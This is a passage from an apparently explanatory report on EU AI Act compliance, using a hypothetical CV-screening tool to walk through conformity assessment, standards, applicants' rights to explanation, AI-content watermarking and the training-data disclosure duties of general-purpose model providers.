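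Every provider may scale its quality management system to the size of its organisation, provided it keeps the rigour needed for compliance. Under Article 63, small and medium-sized companies may also simplify certain elements of the system. The original Act allowed this only for microenterprises, which have fewer than ten staff. Small mid-caps and companies with partner or linked enterprises, such as a parent company, do not qualify for this simplification.

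### Self-assessment or a notified body

Article 43 sets out how a provider must check a high-risk system before sale. For seven of the eight areas in Annex III, including employment, the provider uses internal control, which means that it assesses itself. Springlex's *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control*, from an online edition of EU law, has the three steps. The provider:

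- verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17;
- examines the technical file to assess whether the AI system meets the requirements;
- verifies that the design process and the monitoring after sale match the file.

Nobody outside the company takes part in this assessment, but the last step requires the file to match how developers built the tool, so the company cannot treat the file as a separate exercise. This does not settle whether such self-assessment is credible.

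In the remaining area, biometrics, a provider may choose internal control only if it has fully applied harmonised standards, or the "common specifications" that the Commission can adopt as a substitute. Otherwise a notified body must assess the system. If the police or migration authorities will use the system, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body. A delay in the standards therefore affects biometric companies more than it affects the UK company, which may assess itself with or without them.

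A notified body examines the quality management system and the technical file. Where relevant, Annex VII gives it full access to the training, validation and test data. If the provider's tests do not satisfy the notified body, it must carry out its own. It can demand access to the trained model once it has exhausted other reasonable ways of checking. Its certificate for an Annex III system lasts at most four years, and the provider may then apply for an extension.

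AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices, goes through the assessment that the product's own law requires. The Omnibus clarified that this applies even if the system also falls under Annex III. Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid an outside assessor by following harmonised standards. The manufacturer can still avoid one, but only if it has also applied standards or common specifications covering all the AI requirements.

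### From the first draft to the EU database

Suppose that the UK company plans to make its first sale in January 2028. The file would pass through these stages:

1. During development, the company records its design choices, data sources and test results. Much of this would be hard to reconstruct afterwards.
2. Before the sale, it carries out the three checks of internal control.
3. It signs the EU declaration of conformity, by which it takes legal responsibility for the tool's compliance, and adds a copy to the file.
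4. It attaches the CE marking, the sign that a product meets EU requirements. For software this can be digital.
5. It registers itself and the tool in the EU database under Article 49.
6. After the sale, it updates the file. If it substantially modifies the tool, it repeats the conformity assessment.

The database entry is much shorter than the technical file. It includes the tool's purpose, a brief description of its inputs and operating logic, the countries where it is on sale, the declaration and the instructions for use. Applicants can read the entry but not the technical file, which the company gives only to the authorities. Law enforcement and migration systems go into a section closed to the public, and member states register critical infrastructure systems nationally. Public authorities that deploy Annex III systems must also register their use, but private employers do not have to.

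### What a harmonised standard changes

If a provider follows a harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal, the authorities must presume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. Without such a standard, the provider has to describe its own solution in detail under point 7 of Annex IV and persuade the authority that it meets the requirements.

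Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) listed the status of the main European drafts on 10 July 2026. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft.

| Standard | Subject | Status in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 18286 | Quality management | Approved in the formal vote, awaiting publication |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | In public consultation until 30 July |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | In public consultation until 30 July |
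| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | In public consultation until 20 August |
| prEN 18288 | Taxonomy | In public consultation until 16 July |
| prEN 18281 | Computer vision | Consultation finished; comments under review |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | With the Commission; consultation expected in September |
| prEN 18284 | Data quality and governance | With the Commission; consultation expected in September |

The quality-management standard, since cited in the Official Journal, helps a company organise its work but does not show that a particular tool is accurate or fair. Its legal effect is also not entirely clear, because Article 40(1) ties the presumption of conformity for AI systems to the requirements in Articles 8 to 15, while quality management comes under Article 17. However, a paragraph that the Omnibus added to Article 40 assumes that standards can create a presumption for both groups of articles.

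The standards are late partly because the committees started work while the legal text was still changing. The Commission made its first request in May 2023, a year before the Act was final, and asked for the standards by 30 April 2025. The committees also had to write technical rules about discrimination and other fundamental rights, whereas most product standards deal with physical safety. Each draft must go through consultation, revision and usually a formal vote before the Commission decides whether to cite it. The data and bias standards, which matter most to job applicants, were among the furthest behind in July.

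The standards committees' choices will largely determine what counts as a sufficient file in practice. Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho has pressed the Commission over the transparency of the organisations that develop these standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

### The Article 6(3) exemption

A provider can avoid the technical file altogether if its system falls within Annex III but poses no significant risk. Article 6(3) allows this where the system does one of the following:

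- performs a narrow procedural task;
- improves the result of work that a person has already completed;
- detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing human judgement;
- does preparatory work for an assessment.

The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, meaning one that automatically uses personal data to evaluate things such as their performance at work. The screening tool does this when it scores applicants. A separate program that only converts CVs into a standard format would be much more likely to qualify. But if it lost a third of the text from two-column CVs, an authority might conclude that it materially influenced who got an interview, which would rule out the exemption.

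The provider must write down its assessment before sale and give it to the national authority on request. It must also register the system. The Commission proposed to abolish this registration, but Parliament and the Council only simplified it, as the law firm Cooley explains. They removed from the entry the list of countries where the system is on the market and the short summary of why the provider considers it exempt. The public can still see which of the four conditions the provider relies on, but not its reasons.

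The EU's agency for fundamental rights wants authorities to apply the exemption clearly and narrowly and to monitor how companies use it (FRA, 2025). The shorter entry makes it harder for outsiders to help with this monitoring. An authority can still demand the full assessment, but it first has to suspect a problem, and the entry contains no reasoning for it to check.

### The deployer's fundamental rights impact assessment

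The technical file covers the tool as the UK company designed it, but cannot cover how a particular employer will use it. Article 27 therefore requires some deployers to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. The duty applies to public bodies and private providers of public services, except when they use critical infrastructure systems. It also applies to any deployer that uses AI to assess creditworthiness, or to assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance.

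The German employer in the example is a private company that provides no public services, so it does not have to carry out this assessment, but a city council using the same tool would. A bank would need one for its credit-scoring system but not for its hiring tool. The Spanish consumer organisation CECU criticises the duty's limited scope and minimal procedural safeguards in *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025). The hiring example supports the complaint about scope, since applicants to private companies face the same risks as applicants to a council. The private employer may still need a data protection impact assessment under the GDPR, which covers some of the same ground.

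The council would have to describe:

- how it will use the tool in its recruitment process;
- how long and how often it will use the tool;
- which groups of people the tool is likely to affect;
- what specific harm those people could suffer;
- how staff will oversee the tool;
- what the council will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain.

In similar cases, the council may rely on its own earlier assessment or the provider's, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27*. This saves work, but a provider does not know how many recruiters the council employs or how much time they have to review a ranking. The Omnibus also lets the council refer to relevant parts of its data protection impact assessment instead of repeating them.

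In November 2026 the Commission published a draft template for the assessment. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the template follows the structure of Article 27(1) and that the AI Office developed it with input from FRA. An explanatory notice clarifies who must carry out the assessment, when, and how it relates to the provider's duties. The Commission is accepting comments until 15 January 2027 and plans to turn the final version into an automated online tool.

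From 2 December 2027, deployers will have to use the final template, update their answers when circumstances change and send the results to the market surveillance authority. Article 27 does not require the authority to approve the results, so the council could start ranking applicants without waiting for a reply.

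## What must deployers, users and affected people be told?

The technical file goes only to authorities and notified bodies. The German employer receives a shorter document, the instructions for use. Applicants whose CVs the tool ranks receive a notice and may ask for an explanation. These duties follow the high-risk timetable, so they start in December 2027 for the screening tool. Article 50, which covers chatbots, generated content and deepfakes, has applied since 2 August 2026.

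### Instructions for the deployer

Article 13 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that deployers can interpret the output and use it appropriately. The accompanying instructions must contain "concise, complete, correct and clear information", in the wording of RGPD's *Article 13 Transparency and provision of information to deployers*. For the screening tool, they would have to cover at least:

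- the UK company's contact details and the tool's purpose;
- how accurate the tool is, by what measure, and what could lower its accuracy, such as a two-column CV;
- known or foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse, such as rejecting everyone below the cut-off unread;
- the human oversight measures, such as opening the CV whenever the tool gives a warning;
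- planned changes, maintenance and the hardware the tool needs;
- where relevant, how to collect, store and interpret the logs.

The company must describe the tool's performance for specific groups only "when appropriate", and its features for explaining its output only "where applicable". Article 13 therefore doesn't guarantee that the employer can find out why an applicant scored 41 points, even though the employer has to answer when the applicant asks for reasons.

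The instructions also affect who is to blame if something goes wrong, because Article 26(1) requires deployers to follow them. If the provider writes that a recruiter must read every CV with a warning, and the recruiter doesn't, the employer is in breach. This gives providers some reason to write cautious instructions that a busy recruitment department is unlikely to follow.

### Notices to workers and applicants

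Under Article 26(7), an employer must inform workers' representatives and the affected workers before it uses a high-risk system at the workplace. For the screening tool, the affected workers would include existing staff who apply for another post in the company. The employer does not need their consent under Article 26(7). German law goes further and requires a works council to agree to guidelines for selecting staff, even if AI helped to draw them up.

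Article 26(11) covers outside applicants. Deployers of Annex III systems that make or help make decisions about people must inform those people that they are subject to the system. One sentence in the job advertisement could be enough. Under Recital 93, the notice should also include the system's purpose, the type of decisions it makes and the right to an explanation. Recitals guide interpretation but do not create duties, so an employer that left these details out could argue that it had complied.

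Neither paragraph requires the employer to name the tool or its provider, which makes the public database described in the previous section less useful to applicants. The screening tool's entry includes the instructions for use, which may well mention the problem with two-column CVs. But applicants who know only that "an AI system" assessed them cannot tell which entry to read.

### The right to an explanation

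Article 86 lets a person ask the deployer for reasons after a decision. The text in RGPD's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* sets these conditions:

- the deployer took the decision on the basis of output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III, other than a critical infrastructure system;
- the decision has legal effects or affects the person in a similarly significant way;
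- the person considers that this has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights.

The last condition depends on the applicant's own view, so they don't have to prove discrimination before asking for an explanation. The deployer must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right also covers decisions that a person made with the system's help, so an employer can't avoid it by having a recruiter confirm each rejection.

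The law firm Steptoe's *What are the rights provided by the EU AI Act* explains that EU or national law may also restrict the Article 86 right to an explanation, and that the right does not apply where other EU law already provides it. Article 86 sets no deadline for the answer and gives no right to see the log or the technical file. It is also not among the provisions that carry the 3% fine. An employer that never told applicants about the tool could face that fine, but the penalty for refusing to explain a rejection usually depends on national rules.

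The start date of the right to an explanation is also uncertain. The right is in Chapter IX, as the European Commission's *Article 86* shows, and the Omnibus postponed only parts of Chapter III, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. Article 86 has therefore formally applied since 2 August 2026, but it probably helps nobody before December 2027, for the same reason as the incident-reporting duty. Even after that, applicants may have no right to an explanation under the Act if the tool is old enough to be exempt under Article 111(2).

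### What the GDPR adds

The GDPR already gives people rights over automated decisions, however old the tool is. Article 22 restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. When a company makes such a decision, Article 15(1)(h) entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Scholars long disputed whether this amounted to a right to an explanation, and AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, judged that opinion had come to favour such a right.

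The Court of Justice settled much of the dispute on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated the customer a poor risk. The customer wanted to know how Dun & Bradstreet had reached that result.

The Court held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that a company might tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. A company that relies on trade secrets must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see.

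For the screening tool, a good answer under this judgment might be: "The tool did not read about 30% of your CV. With the full text, it would have given you 68 points, and the cut-off was 60." To produce that answer, the employer would need a readable copy of the CV and would have to rerun the same version of the tool. It could not do this if it had deleted the CV or if the UK company had retired version 4.2.1.

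It is harder to say whether the rejection was "solely" automated, because recruiter R-08 confirmed it. In the earlier case *SCHUFA Holding* (2023), the Court ruled that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. An applicant could argue the same about a ranking that recruiters almost never overrule. If the argument succeeds, the GDPR right applies, and the employer normally has one month to answer. If it fails, Article 86 of the AI Act should apply instead, so a careful applicant would rely on both.

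It is still unclear whether courts will apply the standard from *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* to Article 86. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations under Article 86 must let people challenge decisions effectively. The article's wording can be read to require less, since an employer could describe the tool's "role" in general terms without saying what would have changed the score.

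### Chatbots, deepfakes and published text

Article 50 applies whether or not a system is high-risk. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) divide the article into four duties, two for providers and two for deployers.

Under Article 50(1), providers must design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The Commission considers it obvious for computer-controlled characters in a single-player game, but not for a helpdesk chatbot whose replies could pass for a person's. Providers must give this notice by the start of the first interaction, and a line in the terms of use is not enough. The screening tool only reads CVs, so this duty does not apply to it. If the UK company added a chatbot that interviewed applicants, the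 chatbot would have to identify itself as AI, even if the tool was old enough to be exempt from the high-risk rules.

Article 50(2) requires providers to give synthetic audio, images, video and text a machine-readable mark and to make the content detectable as artificial. Under the guidelines, a summary of a text needs a mark but a translation or a spelling correction does not. The duty also does not cover source code or very short outputs, such as a score. If the tool wrote the recruiter a paragraph about each applicant, each paragraph would probably need a mark.

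Article 50(3) requires deployers to tell people exposed to an emotion recognition or biometric categorisation system that it is in use. Biometric categorisation systems use biometric data to sort people by traits such as age. The article does not require deployers to explain why they use the system, but data protection law may.

Article 50(4) requires deployers to label deepfakes, which the Act defines as AI-made or altered images, audio or video that resemble real people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. A more discreet disclosure is enough in an evidently artistic or satirical work. Deployers must also label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone, such as a newspaper publisher, holds editorial responsibility for it.

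Visible labels protect audiences better than they protect individuals. If an employer uses AI to write an applicant's rejection letter, it doesn't have to tell the applicant, because the letter is not published. The provider of the writing tool must mark the text, but the applicant would have to suspect AI use and run a detector to find the mark.

The grace period for older generators ended on 2 December 2026, and the guidelines do not require anyone to mark content made before August. A large amount of synthetic content is therefore lawfully unmarked, so a missing mark is not evidence that a person made something.

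### How the marks work, and how they disappear

Article 50 requires marking solutions to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible. The voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) sets out technical measures for meeting these requirements. It is separate from the code for general-purpose models. Because no single technique meets all four requirements, the code generally calls for both signed metadata and an invisible watermark.

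| Mark | How it works | How it can be lost |
|---|---|---|
| Signed metadata | The file carries a record of its AI origin, protected by a digital signature | Screenshots, copying the text alone, conversion or upload to a site that removes metadata |
| Invisible watermark | The generator hides a pattern in the pixels, sound or choice of words | Heavy editing, paraphrasing, or regenerating the content with another model |
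| Fingerprint or log (optional) | The provider keeps a condensed description or a record of the output and compares later files with it | Deletion of the record, or changes too large for a match |
| Visible label, for deepfakes and published text | An icon with the letters "AI", or a spoken notice | Cropping or cutting |

To sign metadata, the generator calculates a short string, called a hash, from the content and the record, then encrypts it with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check whether the content or the record has changed. IPTC (2026), the standards body for news media, says that only C2PA, an open standard for recording where content comes from, meets the code's description. The signature reveals tampering with the record, but not its removal. Mondaq notes in a legal commentary on the draft code that copying, reformatting or re-uploading a file can remove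 the record.

A watermark is part of the content, so it can survive a screenshot. John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published a well-known method for text in 2023. Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Before each token, the method uses a secret rule to divide the vocabulary into favoured tokens and the rest, and the model chooses favoured tokens slightly more often than it otherwise would. A detector that knows the rule counts the favoured tokens.

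If the favoured part is half the vocabulary, an unmarked text of *T* tokens contains about *T*/2 favoured tokens, with a standard deviation of √*T*/2. For 200 tokens, that is 100, give or take 7. A watermark might raise the count to 130, which unmarked text would reach by chance less than once in 50,000 times. In a text of only 40 tokens, the same 65% share gives 26 favoured tokens, which unmarked text would reach about once in 25 times. Paraphrasing also makes the watermark harder to detect. If someone rewrites the longer text until only 110 favoured tokens remain, unmarked text would reach that count about once in 11 times.

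The code exempts very short text from watermarking. Plain text of more than 200 tokens needs a watermark but no metadata, because it cannot store it. A PDF or Word file can store metadata, so it needs both. If the employer's writing tool produced the rejection letter as a PDF and a recruiter pasted the words into an email, the signed metadata would be lost and only the watermark would remain.

Signatories must provide a free way to detect their marks, though smaller providers may charge heavy users. Signatories may limit detectors for plain text to verified experts, such as journalists and researchers, because a wrong result could mislead the public. The applicant might then be unable to check the email. Anyone who uses a detector can download a signed result that includes a timestamp and a fingerprint of the file and could later serve as evidence.

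Someone checking whether an image is AI-generated may currently have to try several companies' detectors. The code requires signatories to make their watermark detectors work together by 2 February 2027, for example by including readable information in the content that identifies the right detector.

Signatories must test whether marks survive compression, cropping, printing and scanning, paraphrasing and repeated translation. They must also test against deliberate attacks, including copying a mark onto authentic content, which could make a real photograph look AI-generated. The code sets no maximum error rate or minimum survival rate, so regulators have no agreed threshold for failing a watermark. Until recognised benchmarks exist, companies use their own, and they have to show authorities the test documentation only on request.

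### Who signed, and how often marks survive

According to the European Commission (2026), 266 organisations had signed the code by 18 November 2026. The section on marking had 103 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The section on labelling had 219, including many small agencies and consultancies, Lufthansa, the National Bank of Romania and some Greek and Lithuanian news sites. The list did not include Amazon, the image generator Midjourney or ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices, though *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) names ElevenLabs as a partner in Google's work on its SynthID watermark.

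A company that doesn't sign the code still has to comply with Article 50. Under the guidelines, it should compare its own measures with the code's and may receive more requests for information. For companies that sign, authorities will focus on whether they follow the code and may reduce fines for those that do, but signing is not conclusive proof of compliance.

In 2025, before the duty applied, Bram Rijsbosch and colleagues examined 50 widely used image generators and found that fewer than half marked their images adequately. That October, *The Washington Post* uploaded an AI-generated video with C2PA metadata to eight large platforms, and only YouTube gave viewers any indication that it was artificial. The new duties should improve marking by generators more than disclosure by platforms, because platforms that only distribute other people's content are not deployers under Article 50, and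 the Commission only encourages them to preserve the marks.

### What the rejected applicant would learn

Suppose the applicant rejected on 1 March 2028 writes to the employer a week later and asks for everything the law allows. The job advertisement has already disclosed that an AI system would help to rank applications. Under Article 86, the employer must explain what part the ranking played and the main reasons for the rejection. Under the GDPR's general right of access, the applicant should also receive their own data, including the score of 41 and the warning about unread text, however much the recruiter contributed to the decision. If the UK company hosts the tool, the employer should also name that company, because it receives applicants' data. The applicant could then find the instructions for use in the EU database.

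By October, when the applicant in the earlier example complained, the employer might have deleted the log entry. The employer would still have to explain the rejection but might have little left to base the explanation on.

Even a prompt and complete answer would not include the other 259 applicants' scores, which are their personal data, so the applicant could not check whether people with the same qualifications and a one-column CV ranked higher. The employer also has no duty to tell the applicant how often its recruiters overrule the tool, or whether the tool rejects some groups more than others. The UK company's test reports may contain part of this information, but they are in the technical file, which the applicant cannot see.

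## What must providers of general-purpose models document and publish?

Testing its screening tool won't show the UK company how another firm trained the language model inside it. Article 53 of the Act requires the other firm to record some of this information and share part of that record. The article has applied since 2 August 2025, more than two years before the duties covering the tool itself begin.

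### The four duties

The Omnibus did not amend this part of the Act. The European Commission's *Article 53* requires every provider of a general-purpose model to:

- (a) keep up-to-date technical documentation, with at least the contents listed in Annex XI, and give it to the AI Office and national authorities on request;
- (b) give downstream providers the information listed in Annex XII, and enough besides for them to understand the model's capabilities and limits and meet their own duties;
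- (c) have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- (d) publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used for training, on a template from the AI Office.

Providers of models with systemic risk must keep further records.

The copyright policy in point (c) rests on a 2019 EU directive, which lets companies copy works they can lawfully access in order to analyse them by computer, unless the rightsholder has reserved this right. A newspaper can reserve it by marking its site as off limits to crawlers, the programs that collect web pages. The policy must set out how the model provider detects and respects such reservations. The Act does not require the provider to publish the policy.

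Providers can use the voluntary Code of Practice to show that they meet points (a) to (c). Those that don't follow it must show the European Commission that they comply in some other adequate way. For point (d), providers must use the template, as the Commission's *General FAQ* confirms.

### Which facts go to whom

The transparency chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) covers points (a) and (b). The Commission's accompanying *Model Documentation Form* combines both annexes and shows who may receive each item. The table below draws on that form and adds what the public learns from the training summary.

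| Fact | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | General description | General description | General description | No |
| Number of parameters (the values a model learns in training) | To two significant figures | Range | Range | No |
| Reasons for key training choices | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Sources of training data | By category | By category | By category | By category, with some names |
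| Amount of training data | To two significant figures | To one significant figure | No | One of three bands |
| Measures against bias in the data | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Computation used for training | To two significant figures | Order of magnitude | No | No |
| Energy used for training | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Intended or prohibited uses | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hardware and software needed to run the model | No | No | Yes | No |

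Downstream providers should receive the documentation intended for them without asking, while the authorities receive theirs only on request. National authorities must request it through the AI Office. Each request must state its legal basis and cover only what is strictly necessary.

The form is brief, with recommended lengths of 20 words for the architecture, 400 for the training process and 200 for measures against bias. If a provider can't estimate its energy use because a data-centre company withheld the figures, it may enter "N/A" but should disclose what kind of information it lacks.

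The form seems to require less than the law in two places. The European Commission's *Annex XII* entitles downstream providers to the "number of parameters", but the form gives them only a range, such as 100 to 500 billion. Article 53 also requires the technical documentation to include the model's evaluation results, but the form has no field for them. A provider could therefore complete the form and still not comply with the Act, and the Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

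### Updating, keeping and handing over the documents

A provider that signs the Code must finish the documentation before placing the model on the market, and must update the documentation when relevant facts change. It must keep earlier versions until ten years after the model's release, regardless of when it replaced them.

Signatories must publish contact details for requests. The AI Office sets the deadlines for its own requests. Downstream providers may ask for further information that they need to integrate the model or to comply with the Act, and signatories must answer within 14 days except in exceptional circumstances. Signatories may still protect their trade secrets.

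Signatories must also check the documents for quality and integrity, keep them as evidence of compliance and protect them from "unintended alterations". That wording covers an accidental overwrite better than a deliberate edit after something has gone wrong. The form has fields for a version number and a date. The Code encourages signatories to follow established technical standards, but it does not require a digital signature or an independent timestamp, either of which would help an investigator detect a backdated change.

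### The exemption for open-source models

Points (a) and (b) do not apply to a model that anyone may access, use, modify and distribute under a free and open-source licence, if the provider also publishes the model's parameters and information on its architecture and use. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) exclude research-only licences from this exemption. The exemption never covers models with systemic risk.

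Providers of exempt models still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the content used for training. This is sensible, because engineers can test a model whose parameters are public but can't tell from the parameters which books it was trained on.

The UK company could run an open model on its own servers and keep the same version for as long as it liked, but nobody would owe it the information in Annex XII. It could still insist on the written agreement under Article 25(4), although a small research group may have little help to offer.

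### The training summary, section by section

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) covers data used in every stage of training, from pre-training to fine-tuning. It does not cover documents that a model retrieves while answering a question, unless the model is also trained on them.

| Section | What the provider must disclose |
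|---|---|
| 1. General information | Provider, model and date of EU release; any model it modified; types of content, with the amount of each in one of three bands; latest collection date; languages |
| 2.1 Public data sets | Names and links for large data sets; a general description of the others |
| 2.2 Private data sets | For data licensed from rightsholders, only the type of content, such as text or images; for other private data, names if already publicly known, otherwise a general description |
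| 2.3 Scraped data | Names, purposes and behaviour of crawlers; collection period; kinds of site; the most-scraped domains |
| 2.4 User data | Whether the provider trained on users' prompts or on data from its other services, and which services |
| 2.5 Synthetic data | The AI models that generated it |
| 2.6 Other sources | A description, for example of books the provider scanned itself |
| 3. Data processing | Measures to respect reservations of rights and to remove illegal content |

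The bands for the amount of training text are under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion. Two models in the middle band could differ in the amount of text they were trained on by a factor of almost 10,000. Maynard, who compiled a data set of published summaries, found the bands too coarse for comparing models.

For scraped data, a provider must list the top 10% of domain names, ranked by how much content it took from each. A provider that collected text from 2 million domains would list 200,000. A small or medium-sized company must list the top 5% or 1,000 names, whichever is fewer, so it would list 1,000 for the same crawl.

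MLex's *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* reported doubts about the scope of this rule. One could read the rule as covering only the domains that together supply a tenth of the content, which might be a few dozen very large sites. The template's wording, "top 10 % of all domain names", supports a longer list containing a tenth of all the domains.

Even the longer list leaves out nine in ten domains, so a small blog will probably not appear on it. The Commission recommends that providers tell rightsholders on request whether they scraped a particular domain, but this is voluntary.

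The domain rule also doesn't apply to web pages that someone else collected. Many providers train on Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, which belongs in section 2.1 as a public data set. The provider gives its name and a link there. Outsiders can then look up which sites the archive contains, but only if the provider identifies the edition it used, since Common Crawl regularly publishes new ones.

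A public data set counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of that type used for training. A provider that used 10 trillion tokens of public text, for example, would have to name any data set of more than 300 billion tokens. A collection of 2 million novels, at 100,000 tokens each, would total 200 billion tokens, so the provider could cover it in a general description without naming it.

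The provider must publish the summary no later than the model's release, on its own website and wherever it distributes the model. If it trains the model on more data and the summary needs to change as a result, it must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant. Summaries for models released before August 2025 are not due until August 2027. If the provider of such a model can't reconstruct some of the information, or could do so only with disproportionate effort, it must state and justify the gaps.

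### Rightsholders against trade secrecy

A novelist who wants to sue a model provider has to show that it copied a particular book, but the template doesn't require providers to list individual works, and the AI Office will not check for them either. Open Future, a think tank that had proposed a more detailed template, makes a similar criticism in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*. It welcomed the coverage of all training stages, but objected that the AI Office had replaced precise figures on the size and composition of data sets with broad ranges.

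Developers regard their training data as a competitive asset. Reuters' *EU's new AI rules ignite battle over data transparency* (2024) described it as "one of the industry's most closely guarded secrets", and Slaughter and May's *How to train your GPAI model* notes that developers have become less willing to disclose it as competition has grown. The Commission accepted part of their case, and its template does not require providers to disclose the exact mix of sources. It also requires very little about licensed data, because its rightsholders already have a contract with the provider.

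Providers have a strong case for keeping the proportions of their training data mix and their filtering methods secret, since a competitor could copy them. The case is weaker for scraped domains, because the list need not show how much text came from each site, and site owners can often see a crawler's visits in their server records if the crawler identifies itself. The Commission also took trade secrets into account when it wrote the template, so they are a poor reason to leave a required field empty.

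*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) examines what people would need to know to protect their personal data, and finds that current rules require only general information about data sets and their origins. It proposes either stronger disclosure duties or technical methods that let outsiders verify a provider's claims while revealing less of the data.

### Who has published summaries, and how complete they are

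The largest providers were late to publish summaries of their training data. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (December 2025) found no meaningful summaries for OpenAI's GPT-5 family, Google's Gemini 3 or Mistral's 3-series, all released after the duty to publish them began. OpenAI and Google gave only very brief descriptions of their data in the documents accompanying the models.

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz published the first systematic study of public training-content summaries, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, in March 2026. They searched websites, model repositories and technical reports for summaries published by January 2026. They found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI, but found four from smaller organisations and a similar document from Microsoft for its Phi-4 model.

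The researchers divided the template into 242 items, scored each 0, 0.5 or 1, and weighted the scores by importance. Transparency scores reflected whether the information was clear, complete, consistent and correct, while usefulness scores reflected whether readers could easily find and understand it. Apertus, a family of models from the Swiss AI Initiative, did best, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. Microsoft's Phi-4 received 33% and 25%. When asked whether it had used public data to train the model, Microsoft wrote that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

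The researchers had no access to the training data, so they could score the quality of each summary but not check its accuracy. They left items that did not apply out of the calculation. This helped Bria AI, which trained its image model only on licensed data, had little to disclose and scored 95% for usefulness. One researcher did the scoring and another checked it, but no rightsholders tested whether a highly rated summary helped them. Microsoft may not yet have had to publish a summary for Phi-4, because it first released the model before August 2025.

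Many more summaries appeared around the start of enforcement. On 7 August 2026, AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported an average of about C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. The lab, where two of the study's three authors work, found these gaps:

- No provider had listed the domains it scraped.
- Most providers named Common Crawl but not the edition.
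- Mistral and some others did not name their crawlers, so site owners could not block them by name.
- Microsoft wrote that it "may use" certain filters for illegal content, which leaves open whether it did.
- No summary mentioned the data sources at issue in current lawsuits over AI training.

By early December, the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* tracker listed 80 summaries, 64 of them graded. The table shows a selection of providers.

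| Provider | Summaries graded | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias | 2 | A+ and A | A+ |
| Swiss AI Initiative | 2 | A and B+ | A+ |
| Google | 2 | C+ | C |
| Mistral | 5 | C | C |
| OpenAI | 6 | C+ | D+ |
| Anthropic | 8 | C+ or C | D+ |
| Meta | 3 | C | D+ |
| Microsoft | 8 | C+ to D | C to F |
| DeepSeek | 1 | D+ | D+ |

The lab also listed 46 models that it believed needed a summary but lacked one, including 14 from Google, six from Anthropic and four from OpenAI. This count is preliminary. Google publishes single summaries for whole model families, so it may consider some of the 14 covered. But the tracker includes no models from the Chinese companies Alibaba and Moonshot, so the total may be too low.

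Small organisations earned high grades, so a provider can complete the template without a large legal department. Their grades are weaker evidence of how burdensome full disclosure would be for OpenAI or Anthropic, because several of the small organisations promoted their data transparency from the start, while a large company that rightsholders are already suing has a reason to stay vague.

There is no official register of summaries. Blankvoort and colleagues proposed a central portal, which would save rightsholders from having to search for summaries and make missing ones easier to spot. The AI Office has been sending model providers formal requests for information since 24 August 2026, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

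### When fine-tuning creates a new provider

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on a smaller, more specialised dataset. If the UK company fine-tuned its supplier's model on past job applications, it could itself become the provider of a new model and owe the duties in Article 53.

A company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes a provider if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, which the Commission judges case by case. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains that the Commission generally presumes such a change if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

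Most companies will stay far below that level. A common way to estimate training computation is to multiply the number of parameters by the number of training tokens, and then by six. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 5 trillion training tokens, this gives:

6 × 10^11 × (5 × 10^12) = 3 × 10^24 operations

The threshold would therefore be 10^24. If the UK company fine-tuned the model on a million applications of 1,000 tokens each, it would use:

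6 × 10^11 × 10^9 = 6 × 10^20 operations

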